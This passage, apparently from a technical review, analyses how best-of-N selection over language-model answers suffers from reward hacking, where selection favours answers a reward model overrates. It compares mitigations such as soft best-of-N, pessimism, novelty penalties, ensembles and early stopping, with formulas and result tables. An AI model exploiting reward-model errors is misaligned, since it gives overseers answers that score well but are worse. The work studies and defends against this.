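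The effects are probably small, so the test needs many problems. If the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, 500 problems give a standard error of about 0.45 points. The test would then detect a one-point difference about 60% of the time. With BEACON's 120 problems, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

For open-ended requests such as the story, people would have to compare the answers that the two methods select, though they could skip prompts where both select the same one. With AdaBoN's usual settings, if both methods draw from the same stored answers, they select different ones on only about a quarter of the prompts that get 90 samples instead of 120, and on about half of those that get 240.

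## Can a more cautious selection rule prevent the damage?

Best-of-N always returns the answer with the highest score. A more cautious rule uses the same samples but sometimes returns a different one, either by choosing randomly among several high-scoring answers or by correcting the scores first.

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, expected true reward always rises with the score. The highest-scoring answer is then the best choice, and a rule that sometimes returns a different answer lowers expected true reward. Such a rule helps only when the highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than those with slightly lower scores.

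### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing N answers and then picking one at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × score)

If λ is 0, every answer is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. (The original paper divides by λ instead of multiplying, so its scale is reversed.) With λ = 1, three answers that score 3, 2 and 0 have chances of about 71%, 26% and 4%. With λ = 3, the top answer's chance rises to 95%.

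A fixed λ limits how strongly this rule can select, however many samples the system draws. If scores are normal, the returned answer scores on average at most λ × spread² points above the mean. With λ = 1, that is 4 points for the story prompt and 0.25 points for the conversion prompt, compared with 4.7 and 1.2 points for best-of-64. The same λ therefore allows almost as much selection as best-of-64 on the story prompt but only about a fifth as much on the conversion prompt. If the story scores vary widely because of reward model errors, the rule selects more strongly on the prompt where high scores are less reliable.

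Khalaf and colleagues avoid this in their theory by converting scores to percentiles. The rule then selects about as strongly as best-of-N with λ samples, even if the system has drawn many more.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft best-of-N on a simulated robot. At each step, a model proposed 75 short movement sequences, and a verifier predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier's predictions. They tried four values of λ, and the table shows one of the better ones for each type of error.

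| Verifier's error | Best-of-75: tasks completed safely | Best-of-75: episodes with a violation | Soft: tasks completed safely | Soft: episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts too weak a response to commands | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Predicts too strong a response | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Random noise in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Taking a single sample gave 43.8% safe completion and 10.3% violations. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the safe completion rates have standard errors of about 2 points, and choosing the best of four λ values after seeing the results slightly overstates the soft rule's performance. Two of the soft rule's safe completion rates also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with a perfect verifier, which avoiding the added errors can't fully explain. The score covers only the next five steps, so even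 an error-free score may be a poor guide to finishing the task, and soft selection may help with that too. No single λ was best on both measures for every type of error.

### Tuning the strength with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the program from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses N or λ using true rewards for a sample of answers. Developers have to collect these rewards only once, and could get them from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The program converts proxy rewards to percentiles and finds the setting at which a slight increase in selection strength no longer changes average true reward.

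For best-of-N, this condition is

∫ T(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

where T(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. The middle factor is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. For N = 12 the dividing line is the 92nd percentile, so drawing slightly more samples makes answers above that percentile more likely and answers below it less likely. At the best N, the gain and the loss in true reward cancel.

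For soft best-of-N, the condition is zero covariance between percentile and true reward among the answers the rule might return. λ should rise if the higher-scoring answers are still better and fall if they are worse. The printed theorem calculates this covariance over all returned answers, which is exact only for large N, but the algorithm correctly compares answers within each set of N.

In the earlier example where true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile, ordinary best-of-N averages 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples and 0.03 with 1,000. Soft best-of-N with 1,000 samples and a λ of 14 averages 0.67. Tuning λ therefore prevents almost all of the damage, but the result is no better than ordinary best-of-N with 12 samples. If we knew the percentile curve exactly, we could average almost 1 by returning the answer closest to the 92nd percentile. Soft best-of-N can't do this because it always gives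 the highest score the highest probability.

With trained proxy reward models, Khalaf and colleagues found that a tuned λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. For proxies that made answers worse from the first extra sample, the best λ was 0, which ignores the scores. When the reward model is accurate even for the highest-scoring answers, the tuned λ is very large and the rule loses almost no true reward.

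The tuning depends on accurate estimates of the true rewards at high percentiles. Best-of-N gives those percentiles so much weight that, for N = 100, an estimate from 2,000 labelled answers is about as precise as a simple average over 40 answers. Any error that the judge shares with the proxy also goes undetected.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples for each request and returns the best. The number drawn doesn't depend on the scores. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward.

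### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues use a rule that rises more gently with the score. Each answer gets the weight

max(0, (score − threshold) / β)

and the rule returns an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. For each prompt, it sets the threshold so that the weights average 1. Answers below the threshold are never chosen, and a larger β lowers the threshold and makes the rule more cautious.

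This weighting maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. To calculate that divergence, we divide each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, subtract 1, square the result, average over the model's ordinary answers and halve it. Because of the squaring, the penalty is much larger than one based on KL divergence when selection makes a rare answer far more likely. Making a one-in-a-million answer a thousand times as likely adds less than 0.01 to the KL divergence but 0.5 to the chi-squared divergence.

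Limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from reward model errors. If ε is again the reward model's root mean squared error on ordinary answers, the average size of the error on returned answers is at most

ε × √(1 + 2 × chi-squared divergence)

The corresponding factor for best-of-N is √N, which grows with every sample. The pessimistic rule uses β to limit the divergence, and more samples only bring the rule closer to its intended distribution.

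For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.68, so only the top 32% of answers can be returned, and the highest-scoring answer becomes only 6.3 times as likely as before. Now suppose, as in the earlier case, that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score. Pessimism returns such an answer 0.6% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. But most of this protection comes from selecting less strongly, since ordinary best-of-N with 8 or 9 samples reaches the same average percentile and returns the worthless answer only 0.8–0.9% of the time.

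Huang and colleagues prove that pessimism falls short of an ideal selector by at most a constant times

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage number, which is high when good answers are rare. N doesn't appear in this limit, which holds once N is somewhat larger than the range of the scores divided by β. With the best β, which is ε/√C, the whole limit is proportional to √C × ε, and no method can guarantee substantially better. Strictly speaking, the guarantee is what doesn't get worse as N grows. If the rule happens to do better than the limit at a small N, true reward can still decline towards it.

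The researchers compared pessimism with best-of-N, using up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample for the language model Phi-3-Mini. The MMLU questions are from college mathematics and chemistry.

| Test and rule | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
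| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimism did clearly better than best-of-N on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. Where best-of-N did better, it led by less than one point, so caution reduced performance little with good reward models. Many of the differences on MMLU and MATH are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for pessimism but keeps best-of-N at 8,192 samples instead of using the best N.

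### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Soft best-of-N and pessimism use only the scores, so they can't distinguish an excellent answer from an overrated one with the same score. Khattar and colleagues show this problem with a filter that removed every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe. In the same set of saved situations, the filter still chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The verifier had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, and a larger set of candidates was more likely to include one that combined this error with a high score for progress.

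Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add information from inside the reward model. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model usually sees. It learns the penalty as follows:

1. Take training prompts and let the language model write ordinary answers to them. No human labels or true rewards are needed.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record the hidden state at some middle layer.
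3. Train a second, smaller network to predict that hidden state from the prompt and answer.
4. When selecting an answer, measure the second network's squared prediction error, and subtract λ times this error from the score.

The second network predicts well on the kinds of answers it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The idea comes from "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, but the cautious rule penalizes unfamiliar answers instead. It then returns the answer with the highest corrected score. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

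Yu and colleagues trained the penalty on GSM8K prompts and tested it with a small Llama model and the 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
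| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward model | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The more cautious rule prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by 3.3 points. It also helped on the two harder sets, although the penalty had never been trained on their prompts. The table still shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak on GSM8K, although the text describes steady improvement with N.

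On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model, because the reward model was so poor there. We therefore can't use these tests to measure how much caution hurts results when the reward model is good.

The penalty may also work partly by favouring answers in the right format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required line with the final number, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. This is useful on mathematics problems with a fixed answer format. But a story may be excellent because it is unlike the model's usual ones, and the penalty would count against it while leaving a bad story in a familiar style unpenalised.

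Yu and colleagues found that the penalty needs only a little tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was about 80–81% whenever the penalty had more weight than the score, and 72.5% when it had a fifth of the weight. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state gave at most 74.9% accuracy. A larger second network made smaller prediction errors but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because its predictions were also accurate on unfamiliar answers.

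### Best-of-Tails and its meaning of "heavy"

*Best-of-Tails* varies the amount of caution by prompt. The method scales proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and looks at the gap between each score and the maximum of 1. It assumes that, near the top, the share of answers whose gap is at most g is about

g^(1/κ)

and calls the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 0.5, only 1% of answers score above 0.9, while with κ = 2, 32% do. "Heavy" therefore means that many answers score close to the maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by contrast, a heavy tail means that a few rare errors are enormous. Since these scores have an upper limit, enormous values are impossible.

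The argument for caution on heavy-tailed prompts is that selection has little left to gain when many answers already score near the maximum, while the risk from reward model errors remains. On light-tailed prompts, high scores are rare, and only strong selection finds them. The method estimates κ from the top √N scores, using a standard technique called the Hill estimator, and then sets

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

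where κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-N, and as it approaches 2, the weights rise only in a straight line with the score.

The estimate of κ depends heavily on how close the top scores are to the maximum possible score. Suppose the nine top scores among 64 samples are 0.91, 0.92, ..., 0.99, which gives an estimated κ of 0.87. If the reward model scored every answer to this prompt 0.5 lower, the differences between answers would be the same, but κ would be only 0.08. With κ₀ = 0.1, α would fall from 1.90 to 1.44, making the selection much less cautious. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the general level of each prompt's scores, so some of the variation in caution may be arbitrary.

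The researchers tested the method on three sets of questions with checkable answers, using three language models and four reward models, and on open-ended requests with a gold reward model. They report that it avoided best-of-N's decline at up to 1,024 samples and often reached higher true reward than pessimism. They show these results only in graphs.

The version of pessimism in that comparison is weaker than the one Huang and colleagues proposed, because its formula does not set a threshold for each prompt. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, weighting responses in proportion to their scores favours high scores no more than best-of-2 does, however small the regularisation parameter is. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether adapting to the tail beats pessimism with a proper threshold.

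Combining Best-of-Tails with an adaptive allocation scheme could waste samples. Scaling-Law Guided search sends samples to openings with a high predicted maximum, and the scores for these openings are likely to be near the upper limit. Best-of-Tails would then often select most cautiously from the largest sets of answers. *Best-of-Tails* suggests drawing more samples for heavy-tailed prompts as future work. AdaBoN would probably conflict less with Best-of-Tails, since another draw adds few points when many scores are already close to the maximum.

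### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. For J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the error variance to 63% of a single model's variance, σ², and averaging more models can't reduce it below 50%. If the errors are normal, selecting the best of many answers by the average of four models still introduces 79% as much error as selecting by one.

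*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of reward model ensembles. Both found that averaging reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it, because reward models trained on similar data share errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before preference training.

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the models can't be detected from their scores alone, so checking for disagreement between the models will miss it. If all the models overrate an answer by 3 points, their scores are the same as if the answer really were 3 points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a correctness check.

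In one set of tests, four reward models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. In a separate test with 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, averaging the scores of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. With averaging, the selected answer was still correct on only 10% of problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not clearly improve on a plain average. The language model that generated the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts, so a stronger one could give different results.

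An ensemble reduces quality only slightly when the reward models are good, but it multiplies the compute needed for scoring. It also can't supply information that none of its members has. Nine reward models ranked answers to the hard science questions in Bae's tests no better than chance, so averaging them would probably not have helped much there.

Another approach gives the scorers different weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes these weights on gold rewards and includes the language model's own probability for each answer as one of the scores. Khattar and colleagues adapted this to their robot's safety and progress scores. With a verifier that predicted too strong a response, the tuned weights raised safe completion from 68% to 86% on difficult tasks near people, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all 57 tasks not used for tuning. With a verifier that predicted too weak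 a response, the tuned weights made the results worse.

### When N differs between prompts

The experiments with these rules drew the same number of samples, N, for every prompt. An adaptive scheme changes N from prompt to prompt, and some of the rules should work better than others under that variation.

A single N from HedgeTune is of little use to adaptive sampling, which is meant to vary N between prompts. That N could serve as an upper limit, but the right limit also differs, as it did for the fragile and robust prompts on Gao and colleagues' curve.

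A single λ on percentiles works better, because it stops selection from becoming too strong on prompts that get many samples. But it also weakens selection on prompts that get few. In the example with a peak at the 92nd percentile, a λ of 14 is right for 1,000 samples, but with 12 samples ordinary best-of-N is already close to its best, so there is no need to weaken selection.

Soft selection also works poorly with stopping rules. If a search ends at the first answer above the 98th percentile, and this takes 50 draws, soft best-of-N with a λ of 10 returns that answer only about 18% of the time, so the system usually discards the result of a long search.

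Pessimism is better suited to unequal allocation because β sets the strength of selection, and N mainly has to be large enough. A wide reward spread still makes the rule less cautious, though less so than with soft best-of-N on raw scores. If evenly spread scores cover a range four times as wide, soft best-of-N with the same λ selects as strongly as ordinary best-of-N with about four times as many samples, while pessimism with the same β selects as strongly as ordinary best-of-N with only about twice as many.

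The Hill estimate in Best-of-Tails becomes unreliable when a prompt gets few samples. Its standard error is about 35% of κ with 64 samples and 70% with 6. BEACON used an average of about 6 samples with Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-Tails warns that estimates are noisy below 50 samples.

Caution and ensembles correct each answer's score separately, so their settings don't depend directly on N. But any error left in the corrected scores still has more influence on prompts with more samples.

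Even with equal N, one setting can't suit every prompt if the reward model's reliability varies. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the best β for a prompt is proportional to the reward model's error on it. Developers can't determine that error from the scores, but they could tune β or λ separately for each subject. The Qwen reward model in Bae's tests was far better at recognising correct answers in mathematics than in science, so it would probably need very different settings for the two.

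## Can the allocation rule itself take reward error into account?

An allocation rule could account for reward model errors by drawing fewer samples where a high score is weak evidence of quality. Most adaptive schemes can't do this. Jacobson and colleagues, for example, define a reward model as one that gives higher scores to preferable answers, so their method always counts a higher score as an improvement. A few methods drop this assumption and estimate the errors from the shape of the score distribution, from labelled answers, or from a reward model that also predicts how reliable its own scores are.

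### Tail-tension early stopping

Yano and colleagues estimate each prompt's turnover point during sampling, without labelled answers. Their rule, tail-tension early stopping, works as follows:

1. Fit two normal curves to the scores drawn so far.
2. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower curve has the larger spread, put the means and spreads into the formula for n*, the rough turnover point. Otherwise, keep sampling.
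4. Stop once there are at least 32 answers and n* is no larger than the number drawn. Return the highest-scoring answer.

The rule uses a minimum of 32 samples because the approximation behind n* is poor for small samples. At 32, the approximation is still off by 3–4% on average. Because of this minimum, the rule can't help on prompts where accuracy peaks earlier.

The table compares ordinary best-of-N with early stopping at a planned budget of 8,192 samples. The "hacking" problems are again those where the researchers found reward hacking.

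| Reward model | All problems, best-of-N | All problems, early stopping | Hacking problems, best-of-N | Hacking problems, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RB2) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

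On the hacking problems, early stopping recovered only 29–44% of the accuracy that best-of-N lost between 32 and 8,192 samples. With RAMO, a reward model especially prone to hacking, the paper's graphs show that early stopping had a similar benefit on such problems but did not improve accuracy where it was still rising.

Using a smaller N for every problem would also save samples. Interpolation between the published results puts early stopping 0.1–0.8 percentage points ahead of a uniform cut of the same size at 8,192 samples. At 1,024 samples, the two are about equal. The rule seems to stop on some of the right problems, but mainly at very large budgets.

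Early stopping was also more accurate than Kalayci and colleagues' stopping rule. At an average of 512 samples per problem, it reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 31.5–32.4% for five versions of their rule. They had measured only proxy reward, so this comparison also tests their rule against correctness. All five versions were most accurate at an average of 128 samples or fewer, then lost 0.2–0.4 points as the budget grew. A larger budget changes the outcome only on problems where the rule has not yet stopped, so the extra samples apparently did more harm than good there. This is some of the most direct evidence that a score-based rule can send samples to the wrong problems, although the effect is small.

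### When the fitted curves are wrong

Tail-tension early stopping depends on correct answers having the higher mean reward. If wrong answers have the higher mean, the rule labels them as correct and the correct answers as wrong. If the wrong answers also have the larger spread, the rule never stops, although each extra sample tends to lower accuracy. If the correct answers have the larger spread, the rule can stop just before they would have started to get the highest reward.

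The second mistake is possible in only 1.4% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. They suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least one point. This cuts the share to 0.4%, but it also cuts the share of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

These percentages come from labelled answers, so they don't show how often the fitted curves match the correct and wrong groups. Suppose most answers to a prompt have similar scores, but some are badly formatted and score far lower. The fit may then produce a narrow upper curve and a wide lower one, and the rule may stop even though no badly formatted answer could be selected. Yano and colleagues say the method needs more study where scores do not form two groups or are far from normally distributed.

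Because estimates of n* are so noisy, a single low one can also end a search that should have continued.

### SPLIT: planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, measures the verifier's errors instead of guessing them from the scores. It needs a pilot sample, typically 8–64 answers per task, each with a correctness label and the verifier's verdict or score. From this sample, SPLIT estimates how hard the tasks are, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and whether different language models fail on the same tasks.

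The planner then predicts the success rate of each listed configuration and picks the best one that fits the budget. A configuration specifies which language models to sample and in what proportions. It also specifies either how many times to check each answer or how strict the check should be. The number of samples follows from the budget.

Iyengar tested SPLIT on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering. In each allocation test, the planner used half the tasks for calibration and was scored on the other half. The table gives examples of how many percentage points SPLIT and a fixed rule fell short of the best configuration in hindsight.

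| Decision | Benchmark | SPLIT | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to sample | MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always the strongest model) |
| Which models to sample | CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 3.74 (most accurate model per unit of cost) |
| How many judge calls per answer | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.02 | 2.58 (always one), 3.84 (always nine) |
| How strict a threshold | SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.33 | 2.62 (always 0.5) |

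Across all settings, SPLIT came within 0.02–0.8 points of the best configuration, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. The 12-point loss arose partly because, at the smallest budgets, one sample from the strongest model exceeded the whole budget, so that rule produced no submission. SPLIT's 0.02–0.8 range also depends on using a suitable version of the method for each setting. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates on every task lost 2.36 points, and choosing the version automatically lost 0.56.

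SPLIT can plan well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the configurations. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was common to all configurations, so it didn't affect the choice.

In most of these tests, one configuration is chosen for all tasks, so they don't show whether SPLIT would move samples to the right prompts. One experiment on CodeContests comes closer to testing this, because it stops sampling a task once an answer passes the public tests and moves the unused budget to unsolved tasks. Each new sample goes to the task and language model with the highest estimated chance of producing an accepted, correct answer per unit of cost.

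This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. Most of the gain came from stopping early and sharing the savings. Updating the choice of task and model added only 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. The public tests rarely accept wrong programs, so there was little verifier error to avoid.

SPLIT's evidence is weaker for ordinary best-of-N. On SWE-Bench Verified, its forecasts for best-of-N were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law fitted to the pilot.

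A pilot can also become outdated when developers change the language model. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. This pattern disappeared when the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed.

### BetaPRM: predicting reliability with the score

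A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating the chance that a language model continuing from that step will reach the correct answer. The training data come from sampling, say, 16 continuations of a partial solution and counting how many succeed. Standard training treats the observed share as the true chance, although another 16 continuations could give a different share.

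Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to predict a distribution for the chance of success instead of a single number. The distribution has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the prediction is confident. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, σ is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Training favors distributions that make the observed counts likely, and an extra penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed share.

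The allocation method draws four complete answers, then up to three more batches of four. It scores each answer by averaging μ − 0.5σ over its steps. It stops sampling if the leader's score minus 0.3 times its average σ exceeds every rival's score plus 0.3 times that rival's average σ. For example, a leader with a score of 0.80 and an average σ of 0.05 has a lower limit of 0.785. A rival with a score of 0.75 and an average σ of 0.10 has an upper limit of 0.78, so sampling stops. If the rival's average σ is 0.15, its upper limit is 0.795 and sampling continues.

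The next batch goes to the rival answer with the highest upper limit. The method cuts that answer before the first step that looks bad, or before the most uncertain step if none looks bad, and samples new continuations from there.

Uncertainty about an answer therefore leads to more sampling but lowers the answer's chance of being selected at the end. Under the reliability condition, by contrast, noisy scores make further sampling less valuable. Resampling from an uncertain step makes sense if it produces an answer that the reward model can score with less uncertainty. If the reward model's scores are uncertain for everything on that problem, the extra samples may be wasted.

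The researchers tested BetaPRM on mathematics questions with images. The table shows accuracy when the reward model was based on InternVL2.5-8B, which also generated the answers. The numbers in brackets show how many fewer tokens the adaptive versions used compared with generating 16 full answers.

| Test | Standard, 16 answers | Standard, adaptive by score only | BetaPRM, 16 answers | BetaPRM, adaptive |
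|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 21.4% | 21.4% (47%) | 25.0% | 26.3% (30%) |
| OlympiadBench | 11.3% | 14.7% (54%) | 15.3% | 16.7% (17%) |
| MathVerse | 42.8% | 43.0% (40%) | 44.5% | 45.6% (34%) |
| MathVista | 57.6% | 58.8% (36%) | 60.9% | 62.2% (30%) |

With BetaPRM, adaptive allocation raised accuracy by 1.1–1.3 points while using 17–34% fewer tokens. A second reward model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave similar results. The OlympiadBench accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, so a 1.3-point gain on that benchmark is probably just two more problems solved.

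BetaPRM was more accurate mainly because it selected better answers, which it also did without adaptive allocation. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that allocation by score alone loses accuracy because it can't identify where uncertainty matters, but the table doesn't support this explanation. Allocation by score alone did at least as well as the same standard reward model with 16 full answers, and it saved more tokens.

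Another test turned off early stopping to isolate the effect of choosing where to sample. Sending extra samples to uncertain steps did not beat 16 full answers in any of eight comparisons, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3–1.5 points in six. The researchers suggest that the additional answers can cause an imperfect selector to choose wrongly. The evidence therefore favours using predicted reliability to select answers and decide when to stop, but not yet to decide where to send more samples.

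BetaPRM needs success counts for partial solutions, and the researchers know of only one public dataset for process reward models that includes them. It covers about 3.2 million steps, with 16 continuations for each. Collecting such data requires checking final answers, which would be difficult for stories.

### When overestimation leads to too few samples

Correcting for overestimation can also mean drawing more samples. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use a process reward model to estimate the chance p that one answer will be correct. To have a chance C of at least one correct answer, the system needs about

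ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For C = 99%, that is 7 samples if p is 50% and 44 if p is 10%. If the reward model estimates 50% when the true chance is 10%, the system draws 7 samples and has only a 52% chance of getting a correct answer.

Park and colleagues found that process reward models often overestimate p, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. They therefore retrain the final layer to predict a cautious lower estimate, using the success rates of sampled continuations. They report that this reduces computation while maintaining accuracy. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, use the same sampling formula but predict the whole distribution of p, so developers can choose how cautious to be without retraining.

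The formula assumes that the system can recognise a correct answer when it draws one. On a hard problem where the reward model's scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a lower p leads to more samples but may not lead to a better choice. Park and colleagues limit the number of samples and say that the system could instead answer "I don't know" to the hardest problems or send them to a stronger model.

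Overestimation can also come from using a reward model with the wrong language model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error into two parts:

total error = (score − chance for the training model) + (chance for the training model − chance for the model in use)

If a strong model would finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weaker one only 30%, a score that is exactly right for the strong model is 50 percentage points too high for the weaker one. BetaPRM's κ reflects uncertainty about the strong model's success rate but not the gap between the two models. Qiao and colleagues combine several reward models, giving more weight first to those that best fit held-out success counts and then to those with lower scores. They report more accurate scores and better selection.

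### Three simpler changes

The reliability condition also suggests changes that developers could add to an existing scheme.

| Change | Evidence so far | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each prompt's expected gain by its reliability | Apparently no direct test | True rewards for answers to similar prompts, including many high-scoring answers |
| Cap the samples per prompt | Tests of shared caps and of tail-tension early stopping | True rewards for each kind of prompt, or none with tail-tension early stopping |
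| Check the top answers again | Tests of repeated checks, but apparently not in an adaptive best-of-N scheme | A sample that shows how often the second check accepts right and wrong answers |

**Weighting by reliability.** Developers could label some answers to each prompt and fit a line that predicts true reward from proxy reward. In the model with normal errors, the slope of this line is the reliability. In the earlier example, 20 labelled answers per prompt would be enough to distinguish the reliable prompt A from the noisy prompt B. But labelling answers to every new prompt would largely remove the need for a reward model, so the estimates would have to come from earlier prompts of the same kind.

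A rough estimate of reliability may be enough. If developers estimate B's reliability at 0.2, more than three times its true value of 0.06, the weighted rule divides 128 samples into about 85 for A and 43 for B. The true gain is 2.46, compared with 2.28 for the unweighted rule and 2.49 for the best split. The harder problem is that reliability may vary between prompts that look alike.

Many adaptive schemes already cap the number of samples per prompt, but mainly to limit compute. A cap based on reward error should be low only for prompts where extra samples do harm. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the gold rewards of the fragile and robust prompts add up to 1.98 with 64 samples each. Capping the fragile prompt at 12 samples and giving the other 116 to the robust one raises the total to 2.19. Capping both at 12 lowers it to 1.72, although it also uses far fewer samples. This may help explain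 why *Whether or Where?* found a clear benefit from a shared limit in so few of its tests.

**Checking the top answers again.** A slower but more accurate checker could examine the answers from the highest score down until one passes. Suppose again that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score, so best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. If the second checker rejects 90% of worthless answers and accepts all the others, the risk falls to 9.5%, with fewer than two checks per prompt on average.

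This works only if the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar compared a single language model judge call with a majority vote of nine calls, in a system that picks at random among accepted answers. More calls make accepted answers more reliable only if they raise the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

On MATH-500, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the final success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a second check mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and the success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64. A second check can therefore help more as the number of samples grows.

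Developers could save money by having a stronger judge check only the answers where the reward model is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) tested this idea in reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Sending it the uncertain cases worked better than sending it the same number of random ones. But this approach misses answers that the reward model confidently overrates, and best-of-N may select exactly those. Checking the selected answer on every prompt that received many samples would catch more of them.
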